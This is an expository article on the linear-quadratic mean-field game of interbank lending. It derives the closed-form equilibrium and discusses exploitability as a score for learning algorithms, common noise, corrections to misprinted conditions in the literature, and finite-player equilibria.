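# The linear-quadratic mean-field game as a test case for learning algorithms

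## Games with very many players, and how a learned solution is scored

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of strategic behaviour in a very large population. Each player has a state, such as a position on a map, takes actions that change it, and earns rewards that depend on the distribution of everyone else's states. Researchers use these games to model crowds, road traffic, epidemics and financial markets, and since the late 2010s many have tried to solve them with learning algorithms. Most of these games have no known formula for the solution, but the linear-quadratic game does. Its players have linear dynamics, face quadratic penalties and do best near the population's average. Having the formula makes it convenient to check what an algorithm has learned.

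### From many players to one

The usual solution concept for a game among self-interested players is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. It becomes very hard to compute when there are many players. Ten players who can each stand in 100 places have 100¹⁰ joint positions, and each additional player multiplies that number by 100. In *Bench-MFG*, a collection of test games, Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026) say that standard multi-agent learning breaks down in large populations because of this exponential growth.

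Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, added the objection that an ordinary Nash strategy requires each player to know the states and characteristics of all the others. Since any one player has a negligible effect on another but the mass of players has a large effect on each, they treat the mass as an outside signal. They solve the control problem of one player who faces that signal, then require that players who all behave this way reproduce it. They had first developed the approach for linear dynamics with quadratic costs, where the solution can usually be calculated explicitly, so the linear-quadratic game is as old as the field. At about the same time, Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, reached the same kind of model from problems in economics and finance. They named it by analogy with statistical physics, where an average field replaces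 the forces between very many particles.

A pedestrian crossing a busy square already reasons this way, taking the crowd's movement as given and picking a route through it. Guo and Laurière (2026) use this example in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*. They point out that the assumption is strictly false, since the pedestrian is part of the crowd, but that the error hardly matters when the crowd is huge.

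Huang and colleagues show that in a game with n players who all use the mean-field strategy, a player who switches to another strategy based on its own state can lower its cost by at most an amount of order 1/√n, plus a term for any mismatch between the actual and assumed mix of player types. With a hundred times as many players, the 1/√n term is ten times smaller. Guo and Laurière prove a similar result in discrete time, without a convergence rate, for games in which the crowd affects rewards but not movements. However, the equilibria of games with finitely many players do not always converge to a mean-field equilibrium as the population grows, and there are published counterexamples.

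### The representative player's problem

Time runs in steps n = 0, 1, …, N. At each step the representative player, whose decision problem stands for everyone's, is in a state xₙ and picks an action aₙ, both from finite sets. The population's distribution at step n is μₙ, so that μₙ(x) is the share of players in state x, and μ without a subscript is the whole sequence. A transition rule p(x′ | x, a, μₙ) gives the probability of moving from x to x′ under action a. The reward is rₙ(x, a, μₙ). A policy π assigns to every step and state a probability πₙ(a | x) for each action. A player who starts from a state drawn from μ₀ and follows π while the population follows μ earns on average

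J(π; μ) = E[ Σₙ rₙ(xₙ, aₙ, μₙ) ].

The policy depends only on the step and the player's own state. This is enough because chance averages out in an infinite population. If all players start from the same distribution and use the same policy, the distribution of their states follows the same path every time, so the step number determines it. This would no longer hold if random shocks hit all players at once.

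Two maps now define the solution. The best response map takes a population sequence μ, holds it fixed, and returns the policies that maximise J(π; μ). The other map runs in the opposite direction. It takes a policy π and returns the sequence D(π) that results when everybody uses it, step by step from μ₀:

μₙ₊₁(x′) = Σ μₙ(x) πₙ(a | x) p(x′ | x, a, μₙ), summed over all x and a.

An equilibrium is a fixed point of the two maps combined, meaning a policy π that is a best response to D(π), the population behaviour that π itself produces.

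A small example, simplified from one in *Bench-MFG*, illustrates the maps. There are two places, A and B, and each player chooses once whether to stay or switch. Eighty per cent of the population starts in A and 20 per cent in B. Players who switch lose 0.2. Every player then loses an amount equal to the share of the population in the place where they end up.

If everyone stays, the split remains 80–20. A player in A then loses 0.8 by staying but only 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 by switching, so the best response for players in A is to switch. If they all switch, the entire population is in B, and the best response is to end up in A. If everyone does that, the entire population is in A, and the best response is again to end up in B. Repeated best responses alternate between these two outcomes forever. In equilibrium, a quarter of the players in A switch and everyone in B stays. The split becomes 60–40,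 so a player from A loses 0.6 either way, and a player in B loses less by staying (0.4) than by switching (0.8).

### Model-based and model-free learning

In their survey *Learning in Mean Field Games*, Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024) distinguish two meanings of "learning". In game theory, it is the process by which players adjust their behaviour round after round and may reach an equilibrium. In machine learning, it is improvement at a task through data. Algorithms for mean-field games often combine the two in nested loops. The outer loop updates the population, for example by fictitious play, in which players respond to the average of past population behaviour and so avoid swings like those between A and B. The inner loop holds the current population fixed and finds a best response to it. This is an ordinary single-player problem, so any method for such problems can be used.

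A model-based method has the transition rule and the reward function to hand. It can find a best response exactly by backward induction. Let Qₙ(x, a) be the most a player can still earn after taking action a in state x at step n. At the last step this is just the reward. At every earlier step,

Qₙ(x, a) = rₙ(x, a, μₙ) + Σ p(x′ | x, a, μₙ) max Qₙ₊₁(x′, b),

where the sum runs over next states x′ and the maximum over next actions b. The computation works from the end of the game to its beginning, and the best response picks an action with the highest Q in each state.

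A model-free method has no access to p or r as functions. It sees only samples: a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. From many of these it estimates the Q values, as the algorithm Q-learning does, or improves a policy directly. The population side divides in the same way, since one can compute D(π) exactly from the transition rule or estimate it by simulating many players. (In reinforcement learning more widely, "model-based" also covers methods that first estimate the rules from data. In the experiments on the linear-quadratic grid game by Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, the model-based algorithm simply has the rules.)

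### Exploitability

Laurière and colleagues warn against relying on whether the policy or the population has stopped changing from one round to the next to judge how good a learned policy is. In fictitious play, each round counts for less in the average than the one before, so the changes shrink whether or not the average is near an equilibrium.

The usual score is exploitability, the amount one player could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else keeps the policy:

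φ(π) = max J(π′; D(π)) − J(π; D(π)), with the maximum over all policies π′.

The population is the same in both terms, and only the single deviating player's policy changes. Exploitability φ(π) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium policy. *MF-OMO* (2022), which recasts the search for an equilibrium as an optimisation problem, defines an approximate solution, or ε-equilibrium, as a policy with exploitability of at most ε. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) shows that in a finite population, if enough players all use π, none of them can gain more than φ(π) plus an arbitrarily small amount by deviating.

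In the example with two places, everyone staying put costs the average player 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A lone player who best-responds switches when starting in A and stays when starting in B, at an average cost of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. The exploitability is the difference, 0.32. The same arithmetic for other policies, with players in B always staying, gives:

| Share of A's players who switch | Final split, A–B | Average reward | Reward of a best response | Exploitability |
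|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80–20 | −0.68 | −0.36 | 0.32 |
| A quarter | 60–40 | −0.56 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Half | 40–60 | −0.60 | −0.44 | 0.16 |
| All | 0–100 | −1.16 | −0.04 | 1.12 |

None of these calculations uses the equilibrium. Exploitability is very useful in practice because it requires only a single best response, though computing even that can take a long time in a large game. Laurière and colleagues describe two substitutes. One learns an approximate best response, and the other lets the deviating player choose only among policies from earlier rounds. Either can miss the best deviation, which tends to make a policy look closer to equilibrium than it is.

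How a measure averages over starting states also matters. Perrin and colleagues contrast exploitability with an older measure that includes every possible starting state at every time, and so gives a lot of weight to states that players almost never reach.

Players can do badly even when exploitability is low. Laurière and colleagues give a mean-field version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator earns 3 times the share of cooperators, minus the share of defectors, and a defector earns 4 times the share of cooperators. If all defect, everyone earns 0 and exploitability is 0. If all cooperate, everyone earns 3, but a lone defector would earn 4, so exploitability is 1.

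### Where exploitability falls short

Exploitability scales with the rewards. Multiplying every cost in the two-place example by ten raises the exploitability of staying put from 0.32 to 3.2, although the players face the same choices and the equilibrium has not moved. Perrin and colleagues conclude that the absolute value means little without a reference point, such as the exploitability of the policy with which the algorithm began. They also recognise that dividing by that starting value can give the same policy different scores, depending on where the algorithm began. In the table, the policy under which half of A's players switch has an exploitability of 0.16. That is 50 per cent of the starting value for an algorithm that began with everyone staying, and 14 per cent for one that began with everyone in A switching.

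A score of zero also does not show which equilibrium the algorithm has reached. If the sign of the crowding term is reversed, players gain from company. Everyone gathering in A is then an equilibrium, with an average reward of 0.96, and so is everyone gathering in B, with an average reward of 0.84. Exploitability is zero at both. *Bench-MFG* includes a larger game of this type, with two bars on a short stretch of beach. When players like crowds strongly enough, the game has exactly two stationary equilibria, each with the whole population at one of the bars.

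Exploitability also spans a smaller range in games of this kind. With the sign reversed, the exploitability of staying put is 0.08, a quarter of its former value, because only the few players in B can gain by moving. The experiments in *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (Benjamin and Abate, 2024) showed the same effect. Most of their tasks reward players for behaving alike, so a deviating player can gain little, and the downward trend in exploitability was harder to see than in other work. Benjamin and Abate also reported a second measure.

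Low exploitability doesn't guarantee that a policy is close to an equilibrium, which is the main difficulty for anyone who wants to know whether an algorithm has found the right policy. Cheng and Jaimungal (2023) point out in *Risk-averse mean field games* that, without strong assumptions, an approximate equilibrium need not lie close to any exact one, even when the exact equilibrium is unique. One reason is that rewards can be nearly flat around their maximum. Suppose a player's reward is −½(a − 1)², regardless of what the crowd does. The best action is 1, and a player who chooses 0.9 has an exploitability of only 0.005. The error in the action is 0.1, twenty times the exploitability, and this ratio grows as the error shrinks.

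When the equilibrium is known in advance, one can measure the distance to it directly. Laurière and colleagues suggest comparing populations by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other. In the original two-place example, with A and B one unit apart, turning the 80–20 split into the equilibrium split of 60–40 means moving a fifth of the population by one unit, so the distance is 0.2. Multiplying the rewards by ten does not change this distance. But in most games of interest the equilibrium is not known. Perrin and colleagues began their experiments with the linear-quadratic game, which has a closed-form solution when states and actions are continuous.

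## The game, term by term

In the continuous version of the linear-quadratic game, time runs from 0 to a horizon T, and states and actions can be any real numbers. The rest of the population affects a player only through its average state, m. Over a very short time dt, the representative player's state X changes by

dX = [K(m − X) + a] dt + σ dW.

Here a is the action and W is a Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. Its change over a period of length t has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance t. Each player has a separate W, independent of all the others. The player takes the path of m as given and chooses actions to minimise the expected value of

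∫ [ ½a² − qa(m − X) + (κ/2)(m − X)² ] dt + (c/2)(m_T − X_T)²,

where the integral runs from 0 to T. None of the constants K, σ, q, κ and c is negative. The rewards in the experiments by Perrin and colleagues are these costs with the sign reversed.

### What each term makes a player do

The game depends on the average m and the player's position x only through the gap m − x. If the whole population moved ten units to the right, each player's problem would stay the same.

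K is the strength of a pull toward the average that acts at no cost to the player. If the average stays fixed and there are no shocks, the gap shrinks even when the player takes no action, and with K = 1 it halves every 0.69 units of time. The action a adds to this speed at a cost of ½a² per unit of time. Because this cost is quadratic, covering the same distance faster has a higher total cost. Covering two units of distance by the player's own effort costs 2 if it takes one unit of time and 1 if it takes two.

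The running penalty (κ/2)(m − x)² discourages such patience because it accumulates for as long as the gap between x and m lasts. The terminal penalty (c/2)(m − x)² applies only at time T and gives players a reason to be near the average at the end. Noise keeps opening new gaps, so players have to keep correcting their positions throughout the game.

The cross term −qa(m − x) lowers the cost when a player moves towards the average, because a and m − x then have the same sign. It raises the cost when the player moves away. The reduction grows with the player's distance from the average.

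Suppose K = 1, q = 0.5 and κ = 1, with the average at 0 and a player at −2, so that the gap is 2. The costs per unit of time are then:

| Action a | Effort ½a² | Cross term | Running penalty | Total cost | Speed towards the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | +1 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The action a = q(m − x) = 1 minimizes the current cost. The best action is somewhat larger, because a smaller gap also lowers later costs. An action of 2 has no higher current cost than doing nothing, and closes the gap twice as fast.

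### Banks that lend to each other

Carmona, Fouque and Sun (2013) introduced the game in *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk* as a model of interbank lending. The state is the logarithm of a bank's monetary reserves. Reserves flow from the richer to the poorer of any two of the N banks at a rate of K/N times the difference in their log-reserves. Summing these flows over all the other banks gives the pull K(m − x). The action is the rate at which the bank borrows from a central bank (a > 0) or lends to it (a < 0). The constant q sets the strength of a bank's incentive to borrow when its reserves are below average and to lend when they are above. A regulator could control q through the fees on borrowing and lending, with low fees giving a large q. The constants κ and c set the penalties for departing from the average.

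A bank defaults if its log-reserve falls to a level D before time T. To isolate the effect of lending, Carmona and colleagues first left out the central bank, which gives the earlier model from Fouque and Sun's *Systemic Risk Illustrated* (2013). They simulated ten banks starting at a log-reserve of 0, with σ = 1, T = 1 and D = −0.7, so that a bank defaults once it has lost about half of its reserves. Without lending, each bank defaults with probability of about one half, independently of the others. With K at 10 and then at 100, the ten paths bunched together, and most of the probability moved to the outcome in which no bank defaults.

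Lending has no effect on the average, however. Whatever one bank gains in log-reserves another loses, so the pulls cancel in the sum over all banks and only the shocks remain. The average of N independent shocks behaves like a single Brownian motion of size σ/√N. Carmona and colleagues define a systemic event as the average itself reaching D, and its probability is

2Φ( D√N / (σ√T) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. K does not appear in it. In the example with ten banks the probability is about 3 per cent, whether or not they lend to each other.

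Lending does change how many banks fail in such an event. When K is large, nearly all of them fail because they stay close to the average. Without lending, the probability that all ten banks in the example default is about 0.07 per cent (0.48 to the tenth power). As K grows without limit, the ten banks move identically, and this probability rises to that of the systemic event, which is nearly forty times as high. The finding that lending leaves the chance of a joint collapse unchanged therefore depends on defining collapse by the average. Carmona and colleagues conclude that lending improves stability but also contributes to systemic risk.

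Bringing the central bank back does not change this. In equilibrium, each bank's action is proportional to its gap from the average, by a factor derived in the next section. The gaps add up to zero, so at every moment the banks together borrow as much as they lend. The central bank only has to act as a clearing house and tell the banks what the average is. The outcome is the same as if the banks lent to each other directly at a higher rate, even when K = 0, where there would otherwise be no lending. Individual banks become safer, but the average moves as it did before.

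The model is a crude description of banking. Carmona (2020), in *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory*, calls it "very naive" because borrowers never have to repay, and says its main merit is pedagogical. The model also gives every bank the same importance, although some real banks are too big to fail. A bank that reaches the default level carries on as before, so one default cannot cause another. Because the state is a logarithm, lending preserves the total of the log-reserves but not the total amount of money. If two banks with reserves of 1 and 4 lend until they are equal, each ends up with 2, so the total falls from 5 to 4.

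*Systemic Risk and Stochastic Games with Delay* (Carmona, Fouque and colleagues, 2016) repaired some of this by making banks repay after a fixed time. Repayment reduced the additional liquidity, but the central bank remained a clearing house. Realism matters little for testing algorithms, and the original game was essentially designed to have explicit equilibria. Its inventors point out that even one nonlinear term in the average would make it hopeless to seek an exact solution for finitely many banks.

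### Common noise

So far each shock has hit only one bank. To allow for shocks that hit every bank at once, the 2013 model replaces σ dW with

σ( ρ dW⁰ + √(1 − ρ²) dW ).

The common noise W⁰ is a second Brownian motion, shared by all players and weighted by a constant ρ between 0 and 1. The squares of the two noise weights add up to 1, so changing ρ doesn't change the overall size of a player's shocks. At ρ = 0.5, common noise accounts for a quarter of the variance, and the correlation between any two players' shocks is also a quarter.

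Players' own shocks average out in a large population, but common shocks do not. The average of N banks now behaves like a Brownian motion of size σ√(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/N), which tends to σρ as N grows. With σ, T and D as in the earlier example, the probability of a systemic event is:

| Number of banks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 22% |
| 100 | about 3 in a trillion | 17% |
| Limit of infinitely many | 0 | 16% |

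Having many banks makes the system practically immune to independent shocks but hardly protects it against common ones, so systemic risk in this model depends mostly on ρ. *Optimal Control of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Stochastic Differential Equations with Common Noise* (2025), which extends the model to a continuum of banks that differ from one another, calls common noise essential for this reason. In *Risk-Sensitive Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, Ren and Firoozi (2024) made the banks risk-averse by giving them an exponential cost, and found that this lowered both the probability of individual defaults and systemic risk.

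In the mean-field game, common noise makes m random. At each time, m is the expected state of a player given the common shocks up to then. A player must therefore know the current average, or the shocks that produced it, as well as the time and its own state. When Carmona and Laurière (2019) trained neural networks on the bank game in *Convergence Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms for the Numerical Solution*, they supplied the current average as an additional input. Perrin and colleagues compare the population to a school of fish that stays together as a current carries it along.

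### The convexity condition

For the game to make sense as one in which players want to be near the average, the running cost must not favour being far from it. Write y for the gap m − x. Completing the square gives

½a² − qay + (κ/2)y² = ½(a − qy)² + ½(κ − q²)y².

The first part on the right is never negative. The second is never negative, whatever the gap, exactly when

q² ≤ κ.

This is also the condition for the running cost to be convex in the state and the action together, so the cost of a mixture of two state-action pairs is never more than the same mixture of their costs. If it fails, a player can choose a = qy, which removes the first part and leaves a negative cost that falls without limit as the gap grows. The discount on moving towards the average is then so large that a player can lower its cost by staying far from the average. With q = 1 and κ = 0.5, the cost is −1 at a gap of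 2 and −4 at a gap of 4.

Carmona, Fouque and Sun give the condition correctly, but Perrin and colleagues give it as q ≤ κ² in their appendix. Carmona and Laurière had already made the same error in 2019, and it appears again in Hu and Laurière's 2023 survey, *Recent Developments in Machine Learning Methods for Stochastic Control and Games*.

The misprinted condition, q ≤ κ², can hold when the cost is not convex and fail when it is. With q = 3 and κ = 2, it holds (3 ≤ 4), but the cost is not convex because the correct condition, q² ≤ κ, fails (9 > 2). With q = 0.5 and κ = 0.3, it fails (0.5 > 0.09), but the cost is convex (0.25 ≤ 0.3). The misprinted condition also depends on the unit of time. Since a is a distance per unit of time, q has the unit 1/time and κ has the unit 1/time². Switching from years to months therefore divides both q² and κ by 144, which doesn't affect the correct condition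 but can make the misprinted one change from true to false.

The error does not seem to have affected the experiments. Carmona and Laurière set κ to q² + 0.5 in their runs, which guarantees the correct condition, and the values Perrin and colleagues chose satisfy both versions of the condition.

### Removing the cross term

The same square shows that the game can do without q. Let b = a − q(m − x), the part of the action that goes beyond q times the gap. Putting a = b + q(m − X) into the dynamics gives

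dX = [(K + q)(m − X) + b] dt + noise,

and the running cost becomes

½b² + ½(κ − q²)(m − X)².

The noise and the terminal cost do not change. The result is the original game without a cross term, with K + q in place of K and κ − q² in place of κ. For any path of the average, each choice of a corresponds to exactly one choice of b, with the same movements and the same cost, so the best responses and equilibria of the two games also correspond.

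In the earlier example, K = 1, q = 0.5 and κ = 1 become K = 1.5, q = 0 and κ = 0.75. The action a = 1 at a gap of 2 becomes b = 0. The player still moves towards the average at a speed of 1.5 × 2 = 3, and the cost is still ½ × 0.75 × 4 = 1.5 per unit of time.

So in continuous time q adds no new behaviour, because players with a positive q move exactly like players with q = 0 who face a stronger pull and a milder penalty. In the bank model, a regulator who raises q affects reserves as if it had made banks lend more readily to each other and penalised their departures from the average less.

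K is not an independent parameter either. Two games with the same K + q, κ − q², c, T, noise and starting distribution have the same population paths in equilibrium. An experimenter who varies q while holding K + q and κ − q² fixed is therefore only changing the coordinates of the problem. This equivalence requires that actions can take any real value. If a must be a whole number, b usually is not one, so the two versions of the game may not be equivalent.

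## The closed-form equilibrium

Carmona and colleagues derived the equilibrium from one player's best response to a fixed path of the average. They did this in two ways. One uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, which tracks how sensitive future costs are to the current state. The other uses dynamic programming, which works with the future costs themselves and is easier to follow.

### One player's best response

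Suppose at first that there is no common noise, and let the average follow some smooth path m(t) with speed m′. (A prime denotes a rate of change in time.) Since only the gap y = m − X matters to the player, it can serve as the state. It changes by

dy = [m′ − Ky − a] dt − σ dW.

The value function V(t, y) is the lowest expected cost from time t to the end of the game for a player whose gap is y. Over a very short time dt, the player pays the running cost and then faces V at a slightly later time and a slightly different gap. With the best action, the running cost exactly offsets the expected change in V. This gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation,

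0 = V_t + min { ½a² − qay + (κ/2)y² + (m′ − Ky − a)V_y } + ½σ²V_yy,

where subscripts denote derivatives and the minimum is over the action a. The last term is there because the shocks average to zero but their squares do not. At time T, V equals the terminal cost (c/2)y².

The expression in braces is a quadratic function of a, and it is smallest at

a = qy + V_y.

The term qy is the response to the cross term, and V_y is what closing the gap by one unit saves in later costs.

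With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, V is itself quadratic in the gap. The trial form is V = (η/2)y² + βy + μ, where η, β and μ depend only on time. The best action becomes (q + η)y + β. Substituting this into the equation leaves a quadratic in y that has to be zero for every y, so the coefficients of y², of y and of the constant must each vanish:

η′ = 2(K + q)η + η² − (κ − q²), with η(T) = c

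β′ = (K + q + η)β − ηm′, with β(T) = 0

μ′ = ½β² − βm′ − ½σ²η, with μ(T) = 0.

The first of these is the Riccati equation. (In the appendix of Perrin and colleagues it has the letter a in place of K, a leftover from the notation of the bank model.) It contains neither the path of the average nor the size of the noise. A player therefore reacts to a gap with the same strength, q + η, whatever the crowd is going to do. The crowd's future movements enter only through β, which works out to

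β(t) = ∫ η(s) m′(s) D(t, s) ds,

with s running from t to T. The discount factor D(t, s) starts at 1 when s = t and shrinks at the rate K + q + η as s increases. A player who knows that the crowd will soon move to the right starts moving to the right early, and movements in the near future count for more than distant ones.

### Why the average stays where it started

Now let every player use this best response. Their own shocks cancel in the average, and so the actual average M moves at the speed

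M′ = (K + q + η)(m − M) + β.

In equilibrium M = m, so m′ = β. Substituting β for m′ in the second of the three equations cancels the terms with η and leaves β′ = (K + q)β. Every solution of this equation is a multiple of an exponential function. Since β is zero at time T, it must be zero throughout, so m′ is zero too.

The average therefore keeps its starting value for the whole game. The equilibrium policy and its value function are

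a = (q + η)(m − x), V = (η/2)(m − x)² + μ.

If players expected the average to drift, their own choices would not produce that drift. Take K = 1, q = 0.01 and κ = 0.5, and suppose players expect the average to move at a steady speed of 1, with the end of the game still far off. A player level with the average would then move at a speed of only 0.18, so the real average would fall behind the expected one. Players care about their distance from the average, not where the average is, so none of them has a reason to put effort into moving it.

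Common noise changes little in this argument. A common shock moves the player and the average by the same amount and drops out of the gap, which now changes by

dy = [b − Ky − a] dt − σ√(1 − ρ²) dW,

where b is the average's speed apart from the common shocks. Carmona and colleagues take expectations given the common shocks and again find that b is zero. The average is then

m(t) = m(0) + σρW⁰(t),

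so it moves with the common noise and for no other reason. The Riccati equation had no σ in it to begin with, so η is the same for every value of ρ.

The noise does affect what the game costs, through the constant

μ(t) = ½σ²(1 − ρ²) ∫ η ds,

where the integral runs from t to T. For a given σ, a larger share of common noise makes the game cheaper for each player, because shared shocks open no gaps. In the bank model, these costs do not reflect the danger that common noise poses to the whole system, since they depend only on distances from the average. (The equilibrium policy also happens to be the social optimum, which is unusual for a mean-field game.)

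### Solving the Riccati equation

Riccati equations usually need a computer, but this one has constant coefficients and a single unknown. Define

λ = √(K² + 2Kq + κ) and η̄ = λ − (K + q).

The right-hand side of the equation then factors into (η − η̄)(η + K + q + λ). Let r be the ratio of the first factor to the second. Its rate of change is r′ = 2λr, so it is an exponential function of time, and the terminal condition fixes its size:

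r(t) = (c − η̄) / (c + K + q + λ) · e^(−2λ(T − t)).

Solving for η gives

η(t) = η̄ + 2λ r(t) / (1 − r(t)).

Carmona and colleagues write the same function as a single fraction.

Far from the end of the game, r is almost zero and η is almost equal to η̄, so players behave as if the game went on forever. Near the end, the terminal penalty dominates and η moves to c. Players try harder at the end if c is larger than η̄ and ease off if it is smaller. If the two are equal, η is constant. Carmona and colleagues plotted a case with no terminal penalty (K = q = 1, κ = 2 and T = 100), in which η stays at about 0.24 for nearly the whole game and then drops to zero.

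In equilibrium, a gap closes at the rate K + q + η, which equals λ far from the final time. With q = 0, this rate is √(K² + κ). The pull built into the dynamics contributes K, and the player's own effort supplies the rest, which shrinks as K grows. For κ = 0.5, the long-run feedback gain is 0.71 when K = 0, 0.22 when K = 1 and 0.025 when K = 10. Setting K high therefore leaves an algorithm very little to learn.

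### How far the population spreads

With the equilibrium policy, each player's gap follows

dy = −(K + q + η)y dt − σ√(1 − ρ²) dW.

Let v(t) be the variance of the players' states around their average. It obeys

v′ = −2(K + q + η)v + σ²(1 − ρ²).

The first term is the pull towards the average, which reduces squared distances at twice the rate at which it reduces distances. The second is the spread that the players' own shocks keep adding. The two balance at the long-run variance

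v̄ = σ²(1 − ρ²) / (2λ).

As η is known explicitly, v is too. Writing F for (1 − r(t)) / (1 − r(0)),

v(t) = v(0) e^(−2λt) F² + v̄ (1 − e^(−2λt)) F.

Each player's gap at time t is its starting gap, shrunk by a factor that is the same for everyone, plus normally distributed noise. The population's distribution is therefore a scaled-down copy of its initial distribution, smoothed by the noise. If the population starts with a normal distribution, its distribution remains normal at all later times.

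### A worked example

Perrin and colleagues set K = 1, q = 0.01, κ = 0.5, c = 1 and σ = 3 in their experiments, with 30 steps of length 0.1, so that T = 3. In the continuous game these values give λ = 1.233 and η̄ = 0.223. The table shows the solution without common noise. In one variance column all players start at the average, and in the other half start at −10 and half at 10.

| Time | η | Feedback gain q + η | Variance, all start at the average | Variance, half start at −10 and half at 10 |
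|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.223 | 0.233 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.234 | 2.59 | 31.7 |
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.237 | 3.33 | 11.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.238 | 0.248 | 3.54 | 5.99 |
| 2 | 0.274 | 0.284 | 3.55 | 4.24 |
| 2.5 | 0.408 | 0.418 | 3.39 | 3.57 |
| 2.75 | 0.589 | 0.599 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.01 | 2.77 | 2.81 |

The gain barely changes during the first half of the game and then more than quadruples, with most of the rise in the last half unit of time. An algorithm that learned a constant gain would be nearly right for most of the game but badly wrong at the end.

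The long-run variance is 9/(2 × 1.233) = 3.65. A population that starts at the average gets close to this value but doesn't reach it. By that time the terminal penalty is already making players pull harder, and the variance falls to 2.77. The starting distribution hardly matters by then. The two clusters have merged into a single hump by time 1.5, when their centres are at −1.6 and 1.6 and the noise has given each a standard deviation of 1.9. Perrin and colleagues started their population in two separate bell shapes and saw a similar merger on the grid.

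With ρ = 0.5, the gains in the table stay the same and the long-run variance around the population average falls to 2.74. The average now moves randomly, and its standard deviation across runs reaches 2.6 by time 3.

Without common noise, a player who starts at the average has an expected total cost of 4.24, all of it due to the shocks. Starting 10 away from the average adds 11.2.

The solution also gives the exploitability of any policy of the form a = g(m − x), where the gain g may vary over time. If everybody uses such a policy, the average stays put because the gaps cancel, and the best response is the equilibrium policy. At each moment the expression in braces in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation exceeds its minimum by half the squared difference between the two actions. Adding this up over the game gives

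φ = ½ ∫ (g − q − η)² v dt,

where v is the variance that the policy g produces.

The policy of never acting has g = 0. Its exploitability is 0.82 if everyone starts at the average, so the cost of doing nothing is only 19 per cent above the equilibrium cost. If the population starts in two clusters, the figure is 15 per cent. In this example the free pull alone keeps the cost fairly close to equilibrium, so a learned policy has to be judged against the policy of never acting.

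A gain that is 10 per cent too high at every moment has an exploitability of about 0.006, which is less than 1 per cent of the score for doing nothing.

### Exact equilibria for finitely many players

Unusually, the bank game also has explicit equilibria for any finite number of players, so we can calculate the error in the mean-field approximation. For most games, we can only bound this error.

The N-player game has two natural notions of Nash equilibrium, which differ in what happens when one player deviates. In an open-loop equilibrium, each player commits to a plan that specifies an action after each sequence of shocks. If one player deviates, the others' actions stay the same. In a closed-loop equilibrium, each player commits to a feedback rule that maps the current states of all players to an action, so a deviation changes the states and, through them, everyone else's actions.

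Let x̄ be the average of the N states, including the player's own. Carmona and colleagues show that both equilibria have the form

aᵢ = [q + (1 − 1/N)η] (x̄ − xᵢ), with η(T) = c.

The factor 1 − 1/N appears because a player who moves by one unit drags the average along by 1/N, and so closes only part of the gap. The equations for η are

closed-loop: η′ = 2(K + q)η + (1 − 1/N²)η² − (κ − q²)

open-loop: η′ = [2(K + q) − q/N]η + (1 − 1/N)η² − (κ − q²).

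To see where the difference comes from, let y = x̄ − xᵢ be one player's gap and S the sum of the other players' actions. Apart from noise, the gap changes at the rate

S/N − (1 − 1/N)a − Ky.

In the closed-loop case, the other players apply some gain g to their own gaps. All N gaps add up to zero, so the others' gaps add up to −y and S = −gy. The others therefore move the average back towards the player at the rate gy/N, which increases as the player falls further behind. Solving the player's problem with this effect included, and requiring that its gain also be g, gives the first equation.

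In the open-loop case S is a fixed plan, so the player still benefits from it but cannot get more help by falling behind. The maximum principle introduces a variable p = ηy, the marginal cost of a larger gap. The best action is a = qy + (1 − 1/N)p, and apart from noise p changes at the rate Kp + qa − κy. In equilibrium the actions sum to zero, so the gap shrinks at the rate K + q + (1 − 1/N)η. Using this to calculate the rate of change of ηy, and setting it equal to the rate for p, gives the second equation.

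In the closed-loop equilibrium, players do slightly less because they can rely a little on each other. In the bank model, Carmona and colleagues find more lending in the open-loop equilibrium than in the closed-loop one. Carmona points out that the open-loop actions can be written as a feedback rule, but that this rule is not a closed-loop equilibrium. If everyone adopted it, each player would want to do slightly less because the others would now react.

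The linear term of the open-loop equation has appeared in three versions. The 2013 preprint by Carmona and colleagues has 2(K + q), and Carmona's later survey has 2(K + q − q/N). *Deep Fictitious Play for Stochastic Differential Games* (2019) has 2(K + q) − q/N, which is correct because q enters once with full weight, through the shrinking gap, and once with weight 1 − 1/N, through the rate for p. The choice of version makes a negligible difference when q = 0.01, but it can matter for larger q. One of the preprint's plots uses K = q = 1 and κ = 10. For ten players with these values, gaps close in the long run at a rate of 3.45 in the closed-loop equilibrium and 3.50 in the open-loop one. The preprint's equation gives an open-loop rate of 3.48, which understates the difference between the two equilibria by about two fifths.

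### How good the mean-field approximation is

As N grows, both equations turn into the mean-field Riccati equation. With the parameters of the worked example, the long-run gains are:

| Number of players | Open-loop gain | Closed-loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 0.2125 | 0.2108 |
| 100 | 0.2309 | 0.2307 |
| Mean-field limit | 0.2329 | 0.2329 |

The mean-field gain is about 10 per cent too high with ten players and about 1 per cent too high with a hundred, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Nearly all of the error comes from the factor 1 − 1/N, because a mean-field player ignores its own effect on the average. The choice of equilibrium concept matters much less, even with ten players.

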